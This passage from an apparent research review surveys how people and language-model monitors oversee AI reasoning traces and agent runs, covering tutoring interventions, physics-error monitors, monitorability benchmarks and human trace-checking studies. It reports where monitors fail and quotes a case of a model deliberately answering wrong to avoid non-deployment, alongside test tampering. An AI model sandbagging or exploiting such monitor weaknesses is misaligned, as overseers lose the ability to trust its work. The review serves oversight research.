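People also sometimes told the student that its reasoning was sound. GPT-5.2 classified 4.5% of the Standard human messages and 6.7% of the Oracle human messages this way, but none of the 595 model messages.

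### How much of the solution they revealed

The difference in solution leakage is harder to explain by timing. The table gives the main categories as percentages of all messages and omits several small ones.

| | People, Standard | People, Oracle | Models, Standard | Models, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5.4 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Answer without full explanation | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
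| Strong narrowing or near-solution | 29.7 | 14.3 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| Key mechanism | 27.0 | 18.5 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Rejection of a wrong path | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General reframing hint | 5.4 | 12.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Validation only | 5.4 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models revealed the full solution more often than people did, but neither group did so often. Most of the gap in disclosure comes from messages that reveal almost all of the solution. The models disclosed at least the puzzle's key mechanism 97% of the time in both conditions, compared with 68% for people under Standard and 45% under Oracle.

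So a model with the student's whole attempt and the exact location of the error gave away as much as a model with only one line. Neither the instructions nor the effort of typing obviously explains this. The prompt told the models to teach the student how to solve brain teasers, while participants were told only to help the students solve them, which if anything made it more acceptable for participants to hand over the answer. And the answer is often shorter to type than a hint.

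People intervened about as often and at similar times in both conditions, but their messages differed. Those who had read the full trace were about twice as likely to reject a wrong path, offer a general hint or only validate what the student had written. Perhaps seeing the whole attempt gave them more to respond to besides the answer. But the two conditions had different participants, 25 in each, and nobody wrote more than six messages, so a few people who preferred gentle hints could account for a good part of the difference.

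Validation is an odd thing to send in this setting because, although it doesn't reveal the answer, it may make a student more confident in a mistake. In the Oracle condition, humans sent 13 messages classed as "validation only", but only 12 messages of any kind went to students who were going to be right. At least one of the 13, and probably most, therefore went to a student heading for a wrong answer.

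### The Beetroot puzzle

The puzzle that turns BEETROOT into YOURSELF illustrates these categories. Its list of eight words begins BEETROOT, YEETROOT, YOUTROOT, and the solver has to hear "beetroot yourself" as "be true to yourself".

The student missed the pun. It wrote that each new word moves a letter from the end of the previous one to the beginning, and that this is how the Y gets to the front of YEETROOT, although BEETROOT has no Y. After going through the list this way, the student concluded that the puzzle shows how to spell "yourself" by moving letters one at a time.

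One participant let the student get that far and then wrote that its answer was true but needed simplifying. The message continued, "Simply state the phrase outloud and you will hear the correct answer." This tells the student what to do but leaves it to find the phrase. The hint is rather poor because the student's answer wasn't true, the message doesn't correct the false story about moving letters, and "the phrase" could mean any of the eight words or all of them.

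GPT-5.2's message, sent after the first 50 characters, proposed the same trick of reading aloud but also stated the result. It added that the steps in between only change the letters, which might have prevented the student's later mistake. The explanation is clearer than the human message, but it leaves the student nothing to work out.

### Whether the human messages helped

Anyone who only wanted the right answer would probably choose GPT-5.2's message. We don't know whether the same is true for the other 29 puzzles, because Teo and colleagues report no measure of whether human messages improved the student's answers. The student continued its work from more than 16,000 Standard messages written by models, but the paper gives no results, including H, for the 230 that people wrote.

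People's messages would need an H of about 0.38 to raise the student's accuracy as much as Standard model messages would. This estimate assumes that Standard model messages have the same H on these 30 puzzles as across all the brain teasers, 0.30. At that value, intervening in 94% of episodes raises accuracy by about 28 percentage points. People intervened in 74%, so they would need a net gain of 42 right answers from 111 messages, only 100 of which went to students who were going to fail.

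That seems like a lot to expect from indirect hints to such a weak student, which had usually written most of a wrong solution by the time the hints arrived. But a person who had read that far could address the student's actual mistake, and pointing out that "brink" contains an i may help more than explaining the riddle in general terms.

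## What a model overseer learns from a full reasoning trace

In INT-BENCH's Oracle condition, model overseers left nearly all the successful runs alone, but a program that read only the verdict could have done the same. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 test more directly whether a language model can judge reasoning. They ask a model to read a finished trace and say whether something is wrong with it, without having it write a message. Researchers call a model in this role a monitor.

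### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked eight monitors to find the first false step in 237 solutions to physics problems. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that the best models still often get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered, step-by-step solutions to 79 of them, and all the errors in those solutions are ones the models made themselves.

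The researchers labelled each trace's final answer and reasoning separately. In 130 traces the answer is right and the reasoning is sound, and in 83 the answer is wrong. The other 24 reach the right answer but contain a false step, so a monitor can find the error only by checking the reasoning.

Even experts found it hard to agree on the first false step. Physicists annotated 174 of the traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. Even a good monitor will therefore score low on finding the exact step.

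In the blind condition, monitors saw the problem and the full trace but no reference answer. The table shows how often each monitor missed a faulty trace or flagged a sound one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Monitor, blind condition | Faulty traces missed | Sound traces flagged | Balanced accuracy |
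|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3% | 92% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 62% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66% | 26% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 16% | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 61% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 18% | 0.80 |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 4% | 0.84 |

Three of the eight models were barely better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught almost every error because it flagged almost every trace, much as GPT-OSS-120B intervened in every INT-BENCH episode. Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly learned something from the trace without an answer key. But a strong model can solve the problem itself and compare answers, so they may not have learned it by checking each step.

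### What the reference answer added

In two further conditions, the overseer saw the reference answer. In one, the answer was labelled an unverified proposal. In the other, it was labelled correct, with a warning that reasoning with a false step can still reach a right answer. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.64 in the blind condition, 0.71 with the unverified label and 0.80 with the correct label.

About a third of the gain from certification came from fewer false alarms, since monitors flagged 24% of sound traces when they had the certified answer and about 35% when they had no answer. The rest came from catching more of the traces with wrong answers, where certification raised the share flagged by 30 percentage points, to about 95%. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points, from roughly 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for that change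 runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

When given the certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer traces and Fable 5 flagged 99%, although the two had differed widely in the blind condition. Comparing two answers takes much less skill than checking a derivation. A rule that flags a trace whenever its answer differs from the certified one would catch 83 of the 107 faulty traces with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 0.89, higher than the average monitor achieved with both the certified answer and the full reasoning.

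The certified answer helped monitors locate errors as well as detect them. With it, they named the exact first false step in 38% of faulty traces, compared with 26% in the blind condition. But they also more often flagged a step after the first error, in 35% of faulty traces compared with 21%. An overseer that made the same mistake would put its message after the false step, leaving that step in the text the model continues from.

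Monitors located errors best, at 42%, when they first gave a verdict without the certified answer and then saw it. Even so, they relied heavily on whether a trace's final answer matched the certified one. After seeing it, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18% of the right-answer traces whose errors they had missed.

Missing these errors often does little practical harm. In 8 of the 24 traces, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In 7 the error concerned a side claim, and in another 7 it was a slip that didn't affect the requested result. An overseer who only wants the right answer has no reason to interrupt any of these 22 runs. In the other two, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question asked which group of parameters changes when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge, and whether the last one in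 the group rises or falls. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the last parameter was the resonance frequency, which also falls because the mute adds mass.

### When the certified answer is false

Traces with right and wrong answers differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues also kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer they certified as correct. The test used 82 traces with wrong answers and seven monitors. When the trace's own wrong answer was certified, the monitors' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than when the true answer was certified, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer (the blind condition). Even monitors that did well in the blind condition flagged far fewer traces, with Fable 5's rate falling from 83% to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84% to 27%.

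The monitors also withdrew correct diagnoses. In the blind condition, they located the first false step exactly in 177 cases. They later passed the trace in 2 of these cases when shown the true answer and in 98 when shown the false one.

The reverse test used 50 sound traces and, for each one, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of traces the monitor flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged traces, the monitor criticised not the conclusion but a specific step in the middle of the reasoning that the researchers had labelled sound.

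A monitor can reasonably defer somewhat to an answer certified as correct, because 45% of all traces in this dataset contain a false step, compared with 16% of those with a right answer. But a right answer is weak evidence that a particular equation is correct, and the monitors often dropped an objection to a specific step. Wrong answers are also certified as correct outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be incorrect or physically defective.

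Gemini 3 Flash's good judgement on mathematics in INT-BENCH may therefore have depended heavily on its answer key. The physics results suggest that a mistake in the key would have led overseers to "correct" sound work. The blind condition is a better guide to how overseers perform without a key.

### Reading one step at a time

A live overseer doesn't have the end of the trace either. In one condition, Yeadon and colleagues revealed the trace to the monitor one step at a time, without a reference answer, and had it judge only the newest step. They counted the whole trace as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. Mean balanced accuracy was 0.61, compared with 0.64 when monitors read the whole trace blind, and monitors located the exact error in 20% of faulty traces, down from 26%.

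Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions. A monitor that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps would flag 46% of sound 12-step traces if its mistakes were independent. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82% of sound traces in this condition and Fable 5 about 3%, so repeated decisions cause many more false alarms with a weak monitor. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of seeing the ending, because the monitor also reads in smaller pieces and answers more often.

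To decide whether to intervene, an overseer also needs to know which steps change the outcome. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this by having a model continue many times from different points in a trace and recording the share of continuations that reached the reference answer. At each point, that share estimates 1 − q, where q is the chance of failure without help. A step matters if including it changes the share. Compared with these measurements, the judgements of models that read the text captured only part of how much each step mattered.

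The appendix to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* sorts traces by how this share changes over the trace. In one pattern, the model reaches a point from which it would probably succeed, then goes wrong. A message just before it goes wrong could be very useful, but a reader may not recognise the decisive step from its wording.

### The prompt and the summary

How much a trace helps a reader depends on what else the reader can see. *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how well readers predict correctness from summaries and full traces. According to Yeadon and colleagues, how much either helped varied substantially with the reader's strength and whether the reader could see the prompt. A reader who sees a very hard question can guess that the answer is wrong before reading any reasoning, so success at predicting correctness across many questions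 may partly reflect skill at judging difficulty.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a provider's summary of a model's reasoning may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. An overseer deciding whether to wait could therefore miss signs that the model is unsure or is already fixing its mistake. This concern is plausible, but the paper leaves the effect of summaries to future work.

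### Reasoning compared with actions and answers

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a much larger benefit from reading the reasoning, but their monitors had a different job. *Monitoring Monitorability* tests whether a monitor can detect a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add something to the model's input and test whether the monitor can detect its influence. Others test whether the monitor can tell which solution path the model took, or whether the model did something the researchers can verify independently, such as tampering with tests that no honest solution could pass.

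Monitors saw the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The score is the share of true cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. By the same formula, the blind physics results above would give Fable 5 about 0.70 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.08.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw all three did better still. In one example, a model learns from its prompt that its developers will not deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. It then gives a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary mistake, but its reasoning includes the words "So choose C to be wrong."

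This helps to explain why reading the reasoning helped so much here but so little in detecting hidden physics errors. A model that deliberately picks a wrong answer may say so in its reasoning, where the monitor can read it. But when a model makes a mistake in a derivation without detecting it, the reasoning doesn't flag the error, so the monitor has to check the physics to find it. OpenAI's monitors also had a specific property to look for, whereas an overseer of an ordinary run rarely knows in advance what will go wrong.

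Guan and colleagues varied how much effort a model put into reasoning and found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it required more computation.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the same work, reports that larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and that reasoning models did better when they spent more effort on monitoring. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the monitored model, extra effort improved performance faster when the monitor could read the reasoning. Asking the monitored model a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, and the reasoning it wrote before replying helped more than the reply itself.

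These results vary by behaviour and model. OpenAI reports very low scores on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect reasoning about pleasing the user. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026, as reporting lower scores for Astra's reasoning than for that of earlier models. The finding that most leading models are fairly easy to monitor dates from 2025 and may not apply to their successors.

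### Missed cases and false alarms

A single score can hide which kind of mistake a monitor makes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a miss rate, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor passes, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. Each of the benchmark's 1,505 pairs contains a response that misbehaves and a harmless response to the same task. The misbehaviour covers safety violations, answers swayed by a cue or by social pressure, and responses that exploit a flaw in how the task is scored. Some responses include a reasoning trace, and others include only the solution.

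Yang and colleagues tested 22 models. For most of them, a lower miss rate came with a higher false alarm rate, and open-weight models consistently missed more misbehaviour than proprietary ones. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 154,000 further examples of misbehaviour and harmless behaviour. It got better at detecting misbehaviour similar to its training examples, but did not reliably improve at detecting new kinds.

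Half the benchmark's responses are misbehaviour, a far higher share than most deployments would see. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of misbehaviour and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless runs. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve misbehaviour, it catches 9 of them and also flags 99 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Its OpenAI-style score would be 0.81 however rare misbehaviour was. Guan and colleagues chose their score partly because this stability allows fair comparison between models that misbehave at different rates, but an overseer deciding whether to stop a run also needs to know how common misbehaviour is.

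### Detecting an influence that may not have mattered

Evaluations that add a hint to the model's input have a problem similar to that of needless interventions. A model that chooses the hinted answer might have chosen it anyway, and the evaluator doesn't see what the same run would have produced without the hint.

Suppose a hint points to option C. The model chooses C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it, so the hint caused at least 60 of those 80 choices. The monitor reports the hint's influence in 48 of the 80, or 60%. Guan and colleagues don't want to penalize a monitor for not reporting a hint that had no effect, so they divide this 60% by the smallest share of choices the hint could have caused (60/80, or 75%), which gives a detection score of 0.80. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same correction, taken from a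 benchmark called MonitorBench.

The score of 0.80 assumes that all 48 detections fall among the 60 choices the hint caused. But up to 20 could be runs in which the model would have chosen C anyway, leaving only 28 real detections out of 60, or 0.47. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the common score is an upper bound on the share of caused choices that the monitor detects, and derive the matching lower bound. With p₀ and p₁ as the rates of choosing C without and with the hint, and D as the share of hinted C choices that the monitor flags:

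R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

upper bound = min(1, D/R)

lower bound = max(0, (D + R − 1)/R)

In the example, R is 0.75 and D is 0.60. The second column of figures below changes only how often the model chooses C without the hint.

| | Original example | More C choices without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| C without the hint | 20 | 32 |
| C with the hint | 80 | 80 |
| Choices the hint must have caused | 60 | 48 |
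| Choices the monitor flags | 48 | 48 |
| Upper bound | 48/60 = 0.80 | 48/48 = 1.00 |
| Lower bound | 28/60 = 0.47 | 16/48 = 0.33 |

The common score rises from 0.80 to a perfect 1.00, even though the monitor flags the same number of choices as before. The lower bound falls because more of those flags could now be on runs that the hint didn't change.

Fu and colleagues trained models to describe more clearly how such additions to the prompt affected their answers, and both measures generally improved. But for one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on logic problems with an answer cue, the usual score, which is based on the upper bound, rose by 12.5 points while the one based on the lower bound fell by 6.2. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in a research note in October 2026.

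Random variation adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, OpenAI released most of its datasets and its scoring code, along with a new filter. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter makes the estimates less sensitive to problems dominated by noise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses these evaluations on another developer's model, describes sampling 30 responses to each version of a prompt and using separate responses to select the problems and to score them. Reusing the same responses would favour effects exaggerated by chance, which inflate R and make the two bounds look closer together than they are.

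The bounds are equal when the model never produces the target behaviour without the added input. To measure how often a monitor detects a real influence, evaluators can therefore choose behaviour that the model almost never produces without that input. A hint towards one of four multiple-choice options works poorly for this, because a model guessing at random would pick that option a quarter of the time without the hint.

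## People checking an agent's finished trace

The people in INT-BENCH had the solution on screen while they read, but someone who gives an agent a job usually has only its answer and a record of what it did, and often checks them after the run has ended. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how well people check such records. Each had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. Its trace contains the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and a series of screenshots.

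### How small errors got past people

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan or take over the browser, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the person and the agent. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong results | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three added items, but the cart held two |
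| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer recipes |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

Participants could have spotted these errors. The browser showed the true contents of the cart, and the recipe site showed the heading of the appetizer section. But many participants concentrated on the final result, and some checked further only if it looked odd. A savings figure based on a guessed youth price looks as plausible as one based on the real price. The agent guessed this price in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

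The trace discouraged participants from checking it. Nine of the 12 found parts of it too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. One said it was hard to go back to something they hadn't checked immediately.

Some errors were assumptions that a different user might have accepted. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could get a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who spotted this each wanted a different calculation. The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would probably have found more errors.

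Nobody did these tasks without a trace, so the study can't show how many errors the trace helped people catch. Even a perfect reader would miss some errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In the rest, a reader would have had to look outside the trace, for example by opening the website. The 72% is tentative because Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well the model's annotations agree with people's.

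### Three shorter displays

In the second study, 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first, judged finished runs using three summaries of the trace that the researchers had made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A citation display gave a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each with a checked or empty box, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for trains on Friday.

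Each participant used each display for three tasks, two of which had wrong answers. The full trace was always available alongside the display. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Correct judgements when the agent was right | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
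| Average time per task | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

Participants did best with the specification and, on average, slightly preferred it. They especially liked its list of assumptions. One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other two displays gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

However, each display came with its own tasks, so the specification's six-judgement lead over the flowchart could be due to easier errors. People also spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for citations. Some found it hard to connect the list of requirements to what the agent had done. Part of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the extra reading it required.

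### Why a reasonable process was convincing

Half the participants in the second study accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

The aquarium task shows what is wrong with this inference. A sensible plan is to look up the daily and pass prices, then multiply and subtract. The agent can follow that plan whether it reads the youth price or guesses it. Successful and failed runs therefore look the same at this level, and seeing the plan should hardly change anyone's confidence in the answer. A bad plan is more informative. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child. The flowchart showed little besides the plan, and a good plan rules out only planning errors, which may explain why people did worst with the flowchart.

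Four participants accepted a wrong answer partly because the display showed evidence for it. When more than one screenshot supported a claim, several participants didn't open them all, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on which flaws people notice in written reasoning. They showed each of 800 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk one trace explaining a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some traces unaltered. In others they removed an important premise or step (an omission), added a claim that conflicted with the rest (a contradiction) or invented a detail that was in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). Participants said whether the reasoning contained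 an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Hallucination | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two claims in the trace, but spotting an omission requires knowing what should have been there, as with the appetizer recipes that the agent never opened. Some participants may also have noticed a missing step but excused it because they thought it was too obvious to write down.

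Omissions were the hardest errors for models to detect, too. The six models that Park and colleagues tested detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, a prompt that listed the types of error raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without increasing false alarms. A checklist of possible omissions could help people in the same way, although the experiment didn't test this.

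The researchers also varied the tone of the traces. Readers reported an error in 50% of traces with hedged wording ("might", "seems"), 47% of those with neutral wording and 41% of those with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Trust was the same for confident and neutral traces, at 2.7. These reporting rates average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed trace, so they evidently include clean traces as well. The paper says that confident wording suppressed scrutiny, but it may have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

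These readers didn't trust the system blindly either, since average trust was below the midpoint of the scale even for clean traces. Among people who read a flawed trace, those who reported an error gave a trust rating of 2.0 and those who didn't gave 3.1, close to the rating for clean traces. Readers seemed to trust reasoning less once they saw something wrong with it, but someone who already distrusts a model may also be quicker to report an error.

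### A faster check that caught no more errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or done neither as far as was known. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's usual one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per task.

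The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that seconds and confidence ratings can be compared on one scale. For two separate sets of judgements, the formula is

g = (1 − 3/(4·df − 1)) × (M₁ − M₀)/s

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the new and the usual interface, s is the standard deviation pooled across both sets, and df is the total number of judgements minus two. The first factor corrects for a tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the usual one. The difference of 41 seconds is about 0.67 of the standard deviation of 62 seconds, and the correction reduces this to 0.65. The sign is negative because the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium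 one and 0.8 a large one.

| | Usual interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7) after accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the usual one. The new interface helped participants find errors sooner, but they were also more confident about the 11 they missed.

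Twelve people are enough to show that a kind of mistake happens and to suggest why. One person believing a log that misreports a cart's contents is enough to show that people can be misled that way. But twelve are too few to measure an effect precisely. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so there was no detectable improvement, but there could still be one. The interval for time includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it treats 22 judgements as independent although at most 12 people made them. The researchers also compared several outcomes, and the largest of several uncertain effects is likely to be an overestimate.

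A rise in confidence is still plausible because the annotations, which the researchers again made by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have contributed to the false confidence. One participant justified accepting an answer by saying that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the judgment still rested on whether the process seemed reasonable.

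In a larger experiment, people also liked a new format but didn't judge answers any better. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people check a model's solutions to four mathematical word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. A control group of 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other 37 read reasoning that the model had written for users, in self-contained steps that each stated a goal, the premises and a partial result. They could also click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on.

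| | Written for users | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness are statistically significant, but those in trust and accuracy are not. Accepting every solution would have scored 50%, so neither group did very well. The paper's sample sizes imply that only 13 of the 37 people who read the new format recognised at least one of their two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of 43 in the control group. That difference could also be chance, but it is not evidence that the format helped. Schröppel thinks the length of the new format may have cancelled out its benefits. Self-contained steps have to repeat their context, and the new format averaged about 1,090 tokens (words or pieces of words) per solution, compared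 with 345 for ordinary reasoning.

### Confidence after missing a defect

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and had a defect that made the checks fail in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

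Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. High ratings are expected, since participants moved on only when they were satisfied. It is more worrying that confidence hardly depended on the outcome. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

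People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The ratings were mainly useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, because some people rate themselves as thorough whatever they do. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

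Most of the failures came from testing the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge could both miss this error. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in 6 of the 71 tasks. In another 23, they made only a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times they didn't see what the evidence meant, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. As with the omissions in written reasoning, the hard part was thinking of a case that nothing on the screen suggested.

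After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. Python skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

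A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the apparent fading of the effect as suggestive.

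## Errors that agents correct without help: ReInBench

An overseer of a live run often sees an error that the agent is about to correct. To find out how often this happens, Duan and colleagues built ReInBench from 1,259 recorded traces of agents that worked without an overseer. They identified 1,403 errors in these traces, and the agents corrected 725 of them, or 52%, before the trace ended.

Most of the traces (986) come from OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks such as editing documents, browsing and moving data between applications. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each attempted about 360 of these tasks with a mouse and keyboard. The other 273 traces come from a GPT-5 agent attempting tasks on websites.

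### Onset, recognition and recovery

ReInBench records up to three points for each error. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent shows it has identified the error, either by saying so or by acting to fix it. Recovery is the first step where the observed state shows that the error no longer obstructs the task.

In the flight search described earlier, the error's onset is at step 3, when the agent selects the wrong field. The agent recognises the problem at step 5 and recovers at step 8, so the correction takes five steps, three of them after recognition.

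Recovery means correcting the particular error, so the flight search would count as a recovery even if the agent later chose the wrong flight. An agent can also recover without recognising its error, as happened in 172 of the 725 cases. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages after establishing that one product is over budget and the other meets every requirement. If it then picks the right product, it has left the loop, although nothing in the trace shows that it noticed the loop.

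Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, annotated the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and discussed it until they agreed. The researchers could see the models' labels, so their check was not fully independent.

### How often and how quickly the agents recovered

The agents corrected 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The last column below gives the number of uncorrected errors per 100 traces, calculated from the published counts.

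| Agent | Traces | Errors | Corrected | Share corrected | Left per 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 31 |
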